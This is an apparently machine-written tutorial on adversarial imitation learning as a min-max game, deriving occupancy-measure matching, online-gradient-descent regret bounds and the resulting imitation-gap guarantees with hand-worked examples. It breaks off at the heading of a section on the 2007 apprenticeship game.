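# Adversarial imitation learning as a min-max game solved by online gradient descent, and the regret bounds behind its guarantees

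## Imitation learning as a game over state-action visits

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The program receives no scores for its own attempts. It has to learn a rule for acting that does about as well as the expert, using only what the expert did in each situation. Engineers use imitation learning in robotics, driving and the fine-tuning of language models.

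*Adversarial* imitation learning methods treat imitation as a game between two players. The policy player chooses how to act, and the adversary chooses a reward function on which the expert scores higher than the policy player. The policy player then adjusts to score better on that reward, and the adversary looks for another. They repeat this until no reward function puts the expert ahead by much more than is unavoidable.

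### Decision processes, demonstrations and cloning

The usual setting is a finite-horizon Markov decision process, in which each episode lasts $H$ steps. The first state is drawn from a fixed distribution $\rho$. At step $h$, the environment is in one of $S$ states and the learner picks one of $A$ actions. The state-action pair $(s,a)$ has a reward $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$. These transition probabilities are called the dynamics of the environment. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

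A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ at each step $h$ and state $s$. Its value $V(\pi)$ is the expected total reward over an episode, a number between 0 and $H$. In imitation learning, the reward exists but the learner never observes it. Instead, the learner has $N$ demonstrations, which are independent episodes in which an expert policy $\pi^E$ chose the actions. The measure of success is the imitation gap, $V(\pi^E) - V(\pi)$.

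The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to find the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely. With finitely many states, this policy is a table. If the expert visited state $s$ at step $h$, the policy uses the frequencies of the expert's actions there. In a state missing from the recordings, the usual convention is to choose at random.

At each step, those missing states have a total probability of order $S/N$ under the expert's policy. A wrong action in one of them can lose the reward of every remaining step, up to $H$ in total, and this can happen at any of the $H$ steps. The resulting gap is of order $SH^2/N$, capped at $H$. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) quotes this bound for a deterministic expert. It is the best possible rate for a learner that doesn't know the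 dynamics and can't interact with the environment. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proved that the rate improves to order $SH^{3/2}/N$ when the dynamics are known. Early theory mostly assumed known dynamics or data that covered the environment well. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) traces the later move to unknown dynamics.

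A small example from Xu and colleagues shows what cloning misses. Each episode lasts two steps and starts in one of two good states, $s^1$ or $s^2$, with equal probability. A third state is bad: the learner can't leave it, and every reward there is 0. In a good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to either good state with equal probability, while the other action earns 0 and leads to the bad state. The learner has two recordings of the expert, and both happen to start in $s^1$. One then stays in $s^1$ and the other moves to $s^2$.

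Cloning copies the expert everywhere except in $s^2$ at step one, where it chooses at random and is wrong half the time. With probability ¼, an episode starts in $s^2$ and cloning picks the wrong action, which loses both rewards, so the imitation gap is 0.5. The recordings do contain a clue about what to do in $s^2$, though, because the expert never ends up in the bad state.

### Occupancy measures

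To use that clue, the learner has to compare where policies go as well as what they do. The occupancy measure of a policy is the probability of each state-action pair at each step:

$$d_h^{\pi}(s,a) = \Pr(s_h = s,\ a_h = a \mid \pi).$$

The expected reward at step $h$ is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair times its reward. Adding up the steps gives

$$V(\pi) = \langle d^{\pi}, r\rangle, \qquad \text{where } \langle d, r\rangle \text{ stands for } \sum_{h}\sum_{s,a} r_h(s,a)\, d_h(s,a).$$

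So value is an inner product of two vectors, one that depends only on the policy and the dynamics and one that depends only on the reward. The imitation gap becomes $\langle d^{\pi^E} - d^{\pi}, r\rangle$. If the learner's occupancy equals the expert's, the gap is zero *whatever the reward is*, which matters because the learner never observes the reward. The gap is also small when the two occupancy measures are close. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is at most the summed L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between them. Because both measures sum to one at every step, the gap is at most half that distance, but proofs in this literature often omit the factor of one half.

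The learner does not have $d^{\pi^E}$ itself. It can estimate it by counting: $\hat d^{E}_h(s,a)$ is the fraction of the $N$ demonstrations that pass through $(s,a)$ at step $h$. The matching problem is then

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big\| d_h^{\pi} - \hat d^{E}_h \big\|_1 .$$

The count of state-action visits may be far from the expert's true occupancy (estimation error), and the computed policy may fall short of the best achievable match (optimisation error).

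In the three-state example, suppose the learner copies the expert wherever it has a recorded action, and takes the expert's action in $s^2$ at step one with probability $\beta$. The distance at step one is 1 for every $\beta$, because the recordings never start in $s^2$ and the learner starts there half the time. At step two the learner is in each good state with probability $(1+\beta)/4$ and in the bad state with probability $(1-\beta)/2$. The recorded frequencies are ½, ½ and 0, so step two adds $1-\beta$ to the distance. The total, $2-\beta$, is smallest at $\beta = 1$. Matching therefore recovers the expert's action in a state for which the learner has no recorded action at that step, because that action affects which states the learner visits at step two.

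### From a distance to a game

The step from matching to a game rests on an elementary fact. For any number $x$, the absolute value $|x|$ is the largest value of $wx$ over all $w$ between −1 and 1; the best $w$ is the sign of $x$. Applied to every coordinate at once, this gives the dual form of the L1 distance. *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (2023) states it for probability distributions: their L1 distance is the largest difference in expectation that any function with values between −1 and 1 can produce. Write $\mathcal{W}$ for the set of all $w$ with $|w_h(s,a)| \le 1$ everywhere. The matching problem turns into

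$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}}\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} w_h(s,a)\,\big(\hat d^{E}_h(s,a) - d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\big).$$

Because value is an inner product, the sum is the expert's estimated value minus the learner's value, with $w$ as the reward. The adversary picks $w$ to make this difference large, and the policy player picks $\pi$ to make it small. When $w$ is fixed, the expert's term is constant, so the policy player faces the standard reinforcement learning problem of maximising total reward under $w$.

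At $\beta = ½$ in the example, the adversary's best reply assigns +1 to the expert's action in both good states at step two and −1 to the bad state. Under that reward, both actions in $s^2$ earn −1 at step one, but the expert's action leads to +1 at step two and the other action leads to −1. The policy player's best reply is therefore to always take the expert's action in $s^2$. An ordinary planner needs only a reward function to find the same correction as the distance calculation.

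Sign conventions vary between papers. *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the convention above, in which the adversary picks rewards to maximise expert value minus learner value. Many other papers use costs instead, so the adversary looks for a cost $c$ that is low for the expert and high for the learner, and the payoff is the learner's cost minus the expert's cost. Setting $c = -w$ converts between the two versions. The sign also changes when the adversary learns by online gradient descent, because that method minimises a loss, which here is the negative of the payoff.

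The choice of $\mathcal{W}$ decides which distance the policy player minimises. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, list the classic cases, in which the reward is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features of state and action:

| Rewards open to the adversary | What the policy player minimises |
|---|---|
| Any value between −1 and 1 on each pair | Summed L1 distance between occupancies |
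| Weighted sums of features, weight vector of Euclidean length at most 1 | Euclidean distance between expected feature totals |
| Weighted averages of features | The expert's largest lead on any single feature |

A regulariser, meaning a penalty on the adversary's choice, widens the menu further and yields among others the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

If the reward class is narrow, the true reward may lie outside it, and a policy can then do as well as the expert on every reward in the class and still do badly at the task. Ho and Ermon consider this a common failure of feature-based methods unless someone designs the features with great care. The class $\mathcal{W}$ above avoids this problem because it contains every reward function with values between 0 and 1. But it also lets the adversary exploit every accident of the sample, such as the absence of starts in $s^2$, and with many states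 and few demonstrations most entries of $\hat d^{E}$ are zero. Xu and colleagues play down the choice of distance because all norms on a finite-dimensional space are equivalent up to constants, but those constants can grow with the number of states and actions, so the choice can still matter in a large problem.

### Convex in occupancies, not in policies

Guarantees for these games usually need a payoff that is convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising one. Imitation learning does not meet this condition when the policy is represented by its action probabilities. Xu and colleagues give a two-step counterexample with a single demonstration. Let $x$ be the probability that the learner takes the expert's action at step one, and $y$ the probability that it does so at step two when in the expert's state. The chance of matching the expert twice is $xy$, and the total L1 distance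 is $4 - 2x - 2xy$. A policy that never copies the expert ($x = y = 0$) has distance 4, and one that always does has distance 0. Convexity would require a distance of at most 2 for the policy halfway between them, $x = y = ½$, but its distance is 2.5. Similarly, with a reward of 1 for each matched step, the policy's value is $x + xy$, which is not concave.

The problem comes from the product $xy$, which disappears when the distance is written in terms of occupancy measures. With the two matched occupancies written as $p = x$ and $q = xy$, the distance is $4 - 2p - 2q$, which is linear. The point halfway between the two occupancies is $p = q = ½$, where the distance is exactly 2. This point corresponds to a different policy, $x = ½$ and $y = 1$. Averaging occupancies is equivalent to flipping a coin once before the episode to choose which policy to follow throughout, while averaging action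 probabilities is equivalent to flipping again at every step.

Three facts make this change of variables work in general. The first concerns the shape of the set. A non-negative vector $d$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it respects the flow of probability through the environment:

$$\sum_a d_1(s,a) = \rho(s), \qquad \sum_a d_{h+1}(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} d_h(s',a')\,P_h(s \mid s',a').$$

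These constraints are linear, so the set $\mathcal{D}$ of occupancy measures is a polytope, a convex and bounded region with flat faces.

We can also recover a policy from each point $d$ of $\mathcal{D}$ by division: $\pi_h(a \mid s) = d_h(s,a) / \sum_{a'} d_h(s,a')$. Ho and Ermon cite an earlier theorem that this policy is the only one with that occupancy measure. The exception is in states the policy never reaches, where the division is 0/0 and any choice of actions gives the same occupancy measure. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) chooses actions uniformly in those states. The payoff $G(d,w) = \langle w, \hat d^{E} - d\rangle$ is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in $d$ for fixed $w$, apart from a constant, and linear in $w$ for fixed $d$. Linear functions are both convex and concave, so the game is convex-concave.

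If the dynamics are known, a linear programming solver can find an exact optimum of the matching problem in polynomial time. The game is attractive because it doesn't require known dynamics. As Zahavy and colleagues stress, any algorithm that solves ordinary reinforcement learning problems can serve as the policy player, including algorithms that learn by trial and error without the transition probabilities.

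### The minimax theorem and the saddle point

In any game of this form, moving second is never a disadvantage, so $\max_w \min_d G \le \min_d \max_w G$. John von Neumann's minimax theorem gives conditions under which the order makes no difference. Both $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{W}$ are convex, closed and bounded, and $G$ is bilinear, so

$$\min_{d \in \mathcal{D}}\ \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}}\ G(d,w) \;=\; \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}}\ \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}}\ G(d,w).$$

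The left side is occupancy matching. The right side is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, the older task of inferring what reward an expert is pursuing. It first finds the reward that best separates the expert from all possible learners. Ho and Ermon describe the two sides as dual versions of one problem.

The theorem also guarantees a saddle point, a pair $(d^*, w^*)$ from which neither player gains by moving alone:

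$$G(d^*, w) \;\le\; G(d^*, w^*) \;\le\; G(d, w^*) \qquad \text{for all } d \in \mathcal{D},\ w \in \mathcal{W}.$$

Here $d^*$ is an occupancy measure as close to the demonstrations as the dynamics allow, and the payoff at the saddle point is the remaining distance between the two. This distance can be positive even for a perfect imitator. In the three-state example, the policy player copies the expert exactly, but the distance is 1, all of it estimation error, because every recorded episode starts in $s^1$ and no policy can make every episode start there.

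The reward $w^*$ in the saddle-point pair can be uninformative. If the estimate $\hat d^{E}$ is exact, a reward of zero everywhere is a valid $w^*$, but it contains no information about the task. Partly for this reason, Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019) add a strongly convex penalty on the adversary's choice to make the saddle point unique in *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, which studies systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

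An inexact estimate does not fix the problem either. In the three-state example, one valid $w^*$ puts +1 on the expert's action in $s^1$ at step one, −1 on every other pair at step one, and 0 on everything at step two. Because every pair earns 0 at step two, a planner that maximises this reward need not avoid the bad state, and may return a policy that takes the wrong action in $s^2$ every time. Zahavy and colleagues prove a related general result. Every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, but some convex objectives have only randomised optima, so for those objectives no single reward picks out the right behaviour. Their algorithm therefore returns the average of the occupancy measures from every round of play, rather than planning against a final reward. This average approaches the optimum as long as each player's average regret (its shortfall against the best fixed choice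 in hindsight) shrinks towards zero.

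## From the adversary's regret to a guarantee for the policy: a one-state game worked by hand

How fast the average approaches the optimum depends on how the two players choose their moves. In the simplest arrangement, the policy player solves a complete planning problem in every round, while the adversary only makes a small correction to its reward. Round $t$ goes as follows:

1. The policy player takes the current reward $w^{(t)}$ and finds a policy whose expected total reward is within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$ of the highest possible. This is a best response up to an error of $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$.
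2. The policy player works out the occupancy measure $d^{(t)}$ of that policy.
3. The adversary compares $d^{(t)}$ with the recorded frequencies $\hat d^{E}$ and changes the reward to

$$w^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal W}\big(w^{(t)} + \eta\,(\hat d^{E} - d^{(t)})\big).$$

The reward goes up on pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner, and down on pairs that the expert visits less often. The step size $\eta$ controls how far the reward moves. The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal W}$ replaces a point outside $\mathcal W$ with the nearest point inside. Here $\mathcal W$ is the set of all rewards with entries between −1 and 1, so projecting resets any entry above 1 to 1 and any entry below −1 to −1.

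The third step is online gradient descent. The adversary's loss in round $t$ is the negative of the payoff, $f_t(w) = \langle w, d^{(t)} - \hat d^{E}\rangle$, which measures how far the learner outscores the expert under $w$. This loss is linear in $w$, so its gradient is $g^{(t)} = d^{(t)} - \hat d^{E}$ for every $w$. The gradient step therefore moves $w$ in the direction $\hat d^{E} - d^{(t)}$.

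Zinkevich (2003) introduced the general problem that this method solves in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*. In each round, a decision-maker picks a point from a known convex set before seeing that round's cost function. In one of Zinkevich's examples, a factory must decide what to produce before anyone knows what the products will be worth. The adversary is in the same position because it commits to a reward before the policy player replies.

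### The regret bound

The adversary's regret after $T$ rounds compares its total loss with that of the best single reward in hindsight:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(w^{(t)}) - \min_{u\in\mathcal W}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(u).$$

To bound it, fix any reward $u$ in $\mathcal W$ and follow the squared Euclidean distance from $w^{(t)}$ to $u$. Every entry of $u$ lies between −1 and 1, so resetting an entry of the reward to that range can only bring it closer to $u$. The projection therefore never increases the distance, and expanding the square gives

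$$\|w^{(t+1)}-u\|^2 \;\le\; \|w^{(t)} - \eta g^{(t)} - u\|^2 \;=\; \|w^{(t)}-u\|^2 - 2\eta\,\langle g^{(t)}, w^{(t)}-u\rangle + \eta^2\|g^{(t)}\|^2 .$$

Because the loss is linear, the inner product in the middle is exactly $f_t(w^{(t)}) - f_t(u)$, the adversary's extra loss compared with $u$ in that round. Rearranging,

$$f_t(w^{(t)}) - f_t(u) \;\le\; \frac{\|w^{(t)}-u\|^2 - \|w^{(t+1)}-u\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\|g^{(t)}\|^2 .$$

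So if the adversary does much worse than $u$ in some round, its reward moves closer to $u$ in that round, apart from a correction that is small when $\eta$ is small. It can't keep getting closer forever. When we add up all $T$ rounds, the distances cancel in pairs and only the first and last remain. The last has a minus sign, so we can drop it:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f_t(w^{(t)}) - f_t(u)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\|w^{(1)}-u\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|g^{(t)}\|^2 .$$

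This holds for every $u$, including the best one in hindsight, so it bounds the regret. The same proof works for any convex loss, because a convex function lies above its tangents, so the extra loss is at most the inner product.

The proof holds however the gradients are generated, even if an opponent chooses them after seeing $w^{(t)}$. This matters here because the policy player sees the reward before it replies.

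### How many rounds this takes

For imitation, the two terms are easy to bound. Let the adversary start from a reward of zero everywhere. The reward has $HSA$ entries, and no entry of $u$ is larger than 1 in size, so $\|w^{(1)}-u\|^2 \le HSA$. At each step $h$ the gradient is the difference of two probability distributions, and the squared Euclidean length of such a difference is at most 2, so $\|g^{(t)}\|^2 \le 2H$. Therefore

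$$R_T \;\le\; \frac{HSA}{2\eta} + \eta H T .$$

A small $\eta$ makes the first term large and a large $\eta$ makes the second one large. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{SA/(2T)}$, which makes them equal:

$$R_T \le H\sqrt{2SAT}, \qquad \frac{R_T}{T} \le H\sqrt{\frac{2SA}{T}} .$$

The total regret grows only like $\sqrt T$, so the regret per round goes to zero. Playing $T = 2H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ rounds is enough to push it below $\varepsilon$. Xu, Li and Yu (2021) prove a bound of the same order with twice the constant in *More Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms with Known and Unknown Transitions*.

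For a task with $H=10$ steps, $S=20$ states, $A=4$ actions and a target of $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives $T = 2\cdot 100\cdot 80 = 16{,}000$ rounds, with a step size of 0.05. This is not much computation when the dynamics are known. Planning backwards from the last step takes about $HS^2A = 16{,}000$ multiplications per round, or about 256 million in total. But reducing the target to 0.1 multiplies the number of rounds by 100, to 1.6 million.

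The step size above depends on $T$, which the user has to fix in advance. Step sizes that shrink like $1/\sqrt t$ avoid this and give the same order of regret with a larger constant. No method can improve on the order $\sqrt T$ if the losses are arbitrary. Suppose a fair coin decides in every round whether the loss per unit of a reward entry is +1 or −1. Any choice made before the flip has an expected loss of zero. After $T$ flips, though, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about $\sqrt T$, so the expected loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight is below zero by an amount of order $\sqrt T$. This argument doesn't rule out faster convergence in imitation, where the losses come from a policy player rather than coin flips.

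*Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) studies a harder version of the problem, in which the decision-maker learns only the loss of the point it chose. The adversary in imitation learning has more information, because once it has the learner's occupancy measure, it can compute the loss of every reward it might have chosen.

### From regret to an approximate saddle point

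The regret bound concerns the adversary's rewards, but we want a guarantee for the policy. Deriving it from the regret bound takes two steps, one for each player. We write $\bar d$ for the average of $d^{(1)},\dots,d^{(T)}$ and $\bar w$ for the average of the rewards.

First, because the payoff $G$ is bilinear, the best single reward against all $T$ policies is also the best reward against their average. The definition of regret then gives an exact equality:

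$$\max_{w\in\mathcal W} G(\bar d, w) \;=\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} G(d^{(t)},w^{(t)}) + \frac{R_T}{T}.$$

The left side is the L1 distance between the averaged occupancy and the demonstrations, summed over the steps of the episode.

Second, each $d^{(t)}$ is a best response to $w^{(t)}$ up to $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$. So for any other occupancy measure $d$ we have $G(d^{(t)},w^{(t)}) \le G(d,w^{(t)}) + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$. Averaging over the rounds gives

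$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} G(d^{(t)},w^{(t)}) \;\le\; G(d,\bar w) + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}} \qquad\text{for every } d\in\mathcal D .$$

Together the two steps bound the duality gap of the averaged pair:

$$\max_{w\in\mathcal W} G(\bar d,w) - \min_{d\in\mathcal D}G(d,\bar w) \;\le\; \frac{R_T}{T}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}} .$$

So $(\bar d,\bar w)$ is an approximate saddle point, and only the adversary had to have low regret. To get the statement about matching, let $d^*$ be the occupancy measure closest to the demonstrations. Its payoff against $\bar w$ can't be more than its payoff against the worst reward, which is its distance from the demonstrations. Putting $d = d^*$ in the second step therefore gives

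$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\|\bar d_h - \hat d^{E}_h\|_1 \;\le\; \min_{d\in\mathcal D}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\|d_h-\hat d^{E}_h\|_1 + \frac{R_T}{T}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}} .$$

The last two terms sum to the optimisation error, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$. Xu and colleagues (2021) derive this inequality using the minimax theorem. The comparison with $d^*$ doesn't need the theorem. The duality-gap bound gives another proof of the theorem for this game, because with exact planning the gap goes to zero as $T$ grows.

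The policy player's errors don't build up from round to round. If its planning error varies between rounds, the average error replaces $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$. If the player learns gradually instead of planning afresh each round, its average regret replaces $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$.

When the dynamics are unknown and the policy player has to find each best response by trial and error, learning takes much more work. Zahavy and colleagues analyse this case for tasks without a fixed end, where the learner maximises its long-run average reward. They let the planning error in round $t$ shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, the same rate as the adversary's average regret. Ignoring logarithms and other factors, the total number of environment samples grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$, because the number of rounds and the number of samples per round each contribute a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

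### From a good match to a small imitation gap

The bound so far concerns the match to the recordings, so the estimation error still has to come in. Write $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{est}}$ for it, $\sum_h\|d^{\pi^E}_h-\hat d^{E}_h\|_1$, and let $\bar\pi$ be a policy with occupancy measure $\bar d$. The imitation gap is at most the L1 distance between $d^{\pi^E}$ and $\bar d$, and the triangle inequality, with the recorded frequencies as the halfway point, gives

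$$V(\pi^E)-V(\bar\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{h}\|d^{\pi^E}_h-\hat d^{E}_h\|_1+\sum_{h}\|\hat d^{E}_h-\bar d_h\|_1 .$$

The first sum is $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{est}}$. The second is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ plus the distance of the best achievable match. We don't know that distance, but the expert's own policy is one of the candidates, and its distance from the recordings is $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{est}}$. The best match can't be worse than that, so

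$$V(\pi^E)-V(\bar\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{est}} .$$

Xu and colleagues prove the bound this way in their 2023 paper. The bound includes the estimation error twice because the expert may differ from the recordings by that amount in one direction while the learner's best match differs from them by the same amount in the other.

Restoring the factor of one half that this proof omits improves the bound to $\tfrac12\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{est}}$. In the task with 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, 4,000 rounds instead of 16,000 are then enough to keep the adversary's contribution to the gap below 1.

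More rounds reduce only the first term. For the second, the 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues has a standard bound for plain counting with a deterministic expert. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{est}}\le H\sqrt{\frac{2S}{N}\ln\frac{H}{\delta}} .$$

With 1,000 demonstrations of the same task and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 4.6. Even under the sharper version of the guarantee, the learner could therefore lose almost half of the maximum reward of 10, however long the game runs. The guarantee can also greatly overstate the gap. In the three-state example with the absorbing bad state, the estimation error is 1, so the bound is 2, the most that can be lost in two steps, but the actual gap after exact matching is 0.

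### Ten rounds by hand

The smallest interesting game has one state, one step and two actions. Suppose 70% of the demonstrations contain action 1 and 30% contain action 2, so $\hat d^{E} = (0.7, 0.3)$. The step size is 1, the reward starts at zero, and the policy player breaks ties by choosing action 1.

In round 1 both actions have reward 0, and the policy player takes action 1, so its occupancy measure is $(1,0)$. The adversary adds $(0.7,0.3)-(1,0)=(-0.3,0.3)$ to the reward. Action 2 now has the higher reward, so the policy player switches to it, and the adversary adds $(0.7,0.3)-(0,1)=(0.7,-0.7)$. The reward becomes $(0.4,-0.4)$, and the policy player goes back to action 1. The reward on action 2 is always the negative of the reward on action 1, so the table lists only one of them.

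| Round | Reward on action 1 | Reply | Adversary's loss | Share of action 1 so far | Distance of the average from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 2 | 0.42 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.24 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.06 | 3/4 | 0.10 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 2 | 0.28 | 3/5 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 4/6 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.12 | 5/7 | 0.03 |
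| 8 | −0.1 | 2 | 0.14 | 5/8 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 | 6/9 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.18 | 7/10 | 0 |

After round 10 the reward is back at zero, so the same ten replies repeat forever. No single reply imitates the expert well, since always taking action 1 is 0.6 away from the expert in L1 distance and always taking action 2 is 1.4 away. But the average of the replies is only 0.2 away after five rounds, and it matches the expert exactly after ten.

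No entry of the reward ever reaches 1 or −1, so the projection never changes it, and the reward after $T$ rounds is the sum of the differences between the expert and the learner in each round. Dividing this sum by $T$ gives the difference between the expert and the learner's average. Since the reward's entries never exceed 0.6 in size, the distance between the expert and that average is at most $1.2/T$, which shrinks much faster than the $1/\sqrt T$ rate in the general theorem.

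We can check the regret bound at round 5. The adversary's losses so far add up to 1.00. The learner has taken action 1 three times and the expert would have taken it 3.5 times on average, so the best fixed reward in hindsight is $(1,-1)$, with a total loss of −1.00. The regret is therefore 2.00. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first is half the squared distance from the starting point to $(1,-1)$, which is $2/2 = 1$. The second is half the sum of the squared gradient lengths. Each squared length is 0.18 when the reply is action 1 and 0.98 when it is action 2, so three rounds of action 1 and two of action 2 give a sum of 2.5, and half of that is 1.25. The bound is therefore 2.25, which exceeds the regret by 0.25. This gap is the final distance term that we dropped in the proof. The reward after round 5 is $(0.5,-0.5)$, its squared distance from $(1,-1)$ is 0.5, and half of that is 0.25.

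The conversion is looser. It guarantees a distance of at most $2.00/5 = 0.4$ after five rounds, while the true distance is 0.2. The difference is the adversary's average loss, which comes from the policy player's replies beating the expert on the current round's reward. The proof leaves out this advantage.

At step size $\eta = 1$, the adversary loses 2.10 in every cycle of ten rounds, while the best fixed reward has zero net loss. The adversary's regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$, and the guarantee never gets much below 0.21, even though the actual distance goes to zero. The theorem's step size for this game, $1/\sqrt T$, would shrink all the rewards by the same factor. The planner's replies depend only on which action has the higher reward, so they and the resulting policy would not change. The adversary's losses would shrink, however, and the guarantee would then go to zero along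 with the distance.

In general, small steps do matter for the policy. Suppose the adversary always switched to the reward that is worst for the latest policy. It would choose $(-1,1)$ after action 1 and $(1,-1)$ after action 2. The policy player would then alternate between the two actions, and its average would settle at $(0.5,0.5)$, a distance of 0.4 from the expert. The adversary's choice of reward must also depend on earlier rounds, and with gradient steps it does.

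### What to average

The guarantee is about the average of the occupancy measures, but using the result requires a policy. There are two correct ways to get one.

One is a mixture, which picks one of the $T$ policies uniformly at random before each episode and follows it until the end, so its occupancy measure is $\bar d$. Drawing only once and keeping that policy gives the same gap on average, but the chosen policy may have a larger gap, and in the one-state game every possible draw is bad. Xu and colleagues (2023) use Markov's inequality to bound this risk. As long as no policy beats the expert, the probability of drawing one with a gap of at least $\varepsilon$ is at most the average gap divided by $\varepsilon$. For this bound to guarantee a 95% chance of a gap below 1, the average gap must be at most 0.05.

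The other way is to read a single policy off the averaged occupancy by division, which here works out as

$$\bar\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_t d^{(t)}_h(s)\,\pi^{(t)}_h(a\mid s)}{\sum_t d^{(t)}_h(s)},$$

where $d^{(t)}_h(s)$ is the probability that the policy of round $t$ is in state $s$ at step $h$. It is a weighted average of the action probabilities, in which each policy counts in proportion to how often it visits the state. The algorithm only has to store a running sum of $HSA$ numbers, 800 in the task above, rather than 16,000 separate policies. But it does need the occupancy measures themselves, which are hard to compute in large problems or when the dynamics are unknown.

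The tempting shortcut is to average the action probabilities in each state with equal weights. In the one-state game this happens to be correct, because every policy visits the only state equally often. With two steps it can go wrong. Suppose that at step one the learner chooses to go left or right, and at step two it chooses between actions $a$ and $b$ in the state where it has arrived. The expert goes left or right with equal probability and then always takes $a$. The game has produced two policies:

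- The first goes left and takes $a$ there. In the right-hand state, which it never visits, its table happens to contain $b$.
- The second goes right and takes $a$ there, and its table happens to contain $b$ in the left-hand state.

Each policy alone is at a total distance of 2 from the expert. A mixture of the two matches the expert exactly. So does the policy from the formula, because a policy that never visits a state has zero weight there. Equal weights give a different result:

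| Way of combining the two policies | Chance of action $a$ at step two | Total distance from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, one draw per episode | 1 | 0 |
| Policy read off the averaged occupancy | 1 | 0 |
| Equal average of action probabilities | ½ | 1 |

If action $a$ at step two is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, the shortcut loses half of the expert's reward because it takes actions that neither policy ever took in practice.

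Averaging the rewards and finding the best policy for the average doesn't work either. Over the ten rounds of the one-state game, the average reward is $(0.15,-0.15)$, and the best response to it is to take action 1 every time.

### The last policy

Practitioners would rather keep the final policy than an average, particularly when the policy is a large neural network, but the argument above gives no guarantee for the final policy. In the one-state game, the final policy is at least 0.6 away from the expert whenever the game stops, and a better adversary wouldn't help. A best response puts all its weight on whichever action currently has the higher reward, so it can't match the expert's 70–30 mix unless the rewards are exactly tied.

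For the last policy to converge, the policy player has to move in small steps too. But ordinary gradient steps for both players aren't enough. Let $x$ be the learner's probability of taking action 1 and $y$ the reward on action 1, with $-y$ on action 2. The saddle point is $x=0.7$, $y=0$. If both players take a gradient step at the same time, the updates are

$$x \leftarrow x+\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y+\eta(0.7-x).$$

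Each update rotates the pair around the saddle point. It also multiplies the squared distance from that point by $1+\eta^2$, or 1.25 with $\eta = ½$, until $x$ or $y$ reaches its limit.

The extragradient method fixes this by having both players take a trial step, compute the gradients there, and then use those gradients to take the real step from where they started. In this game, each round then multiplies the squared distance by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is about 0.81 with $\eta=½$. If the learner starts at $x=0.5$ with a reward of zero, the pair spirals in from a distance of 0.2 to about 0.025 in twenty rounds. The method needs two gradient computations per round. Optimistic gradient methods avoid most of the extra computation by predicting the next gradient from the last two, stepping along $2g^{(t)}-g^{(t-1)}$ instead of $g^{(t)}$.

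For bilinear games on polytopes, which include occupancy matching, the last pair of the optimistic method converges to a saddle point, and the distance eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round. That factor depends on the game and can be very close to 1. In general, the last extragradient pair has a worst-case duality gap of order $1/\sqrt T$, while the average of the extragradient pairs has a gap of order $1/T$.

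These results are hard to use in imitation learning because they require the policy player to take projected gradient steps in the space of occupancy measures. That space is the interval from 0 to 1 in the one-state game, but with many states and steps, projecting onto it means solving an optimisation problem with all the flow constraints, which contain the transition probabilities. Gradient steps on action probabilities or network weights avoid the projection, but they make the game non-convex for the policy player, so the convergence proofs don't apply.

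## The 2007 apprenticeship game: multiplicative weights as the adversary

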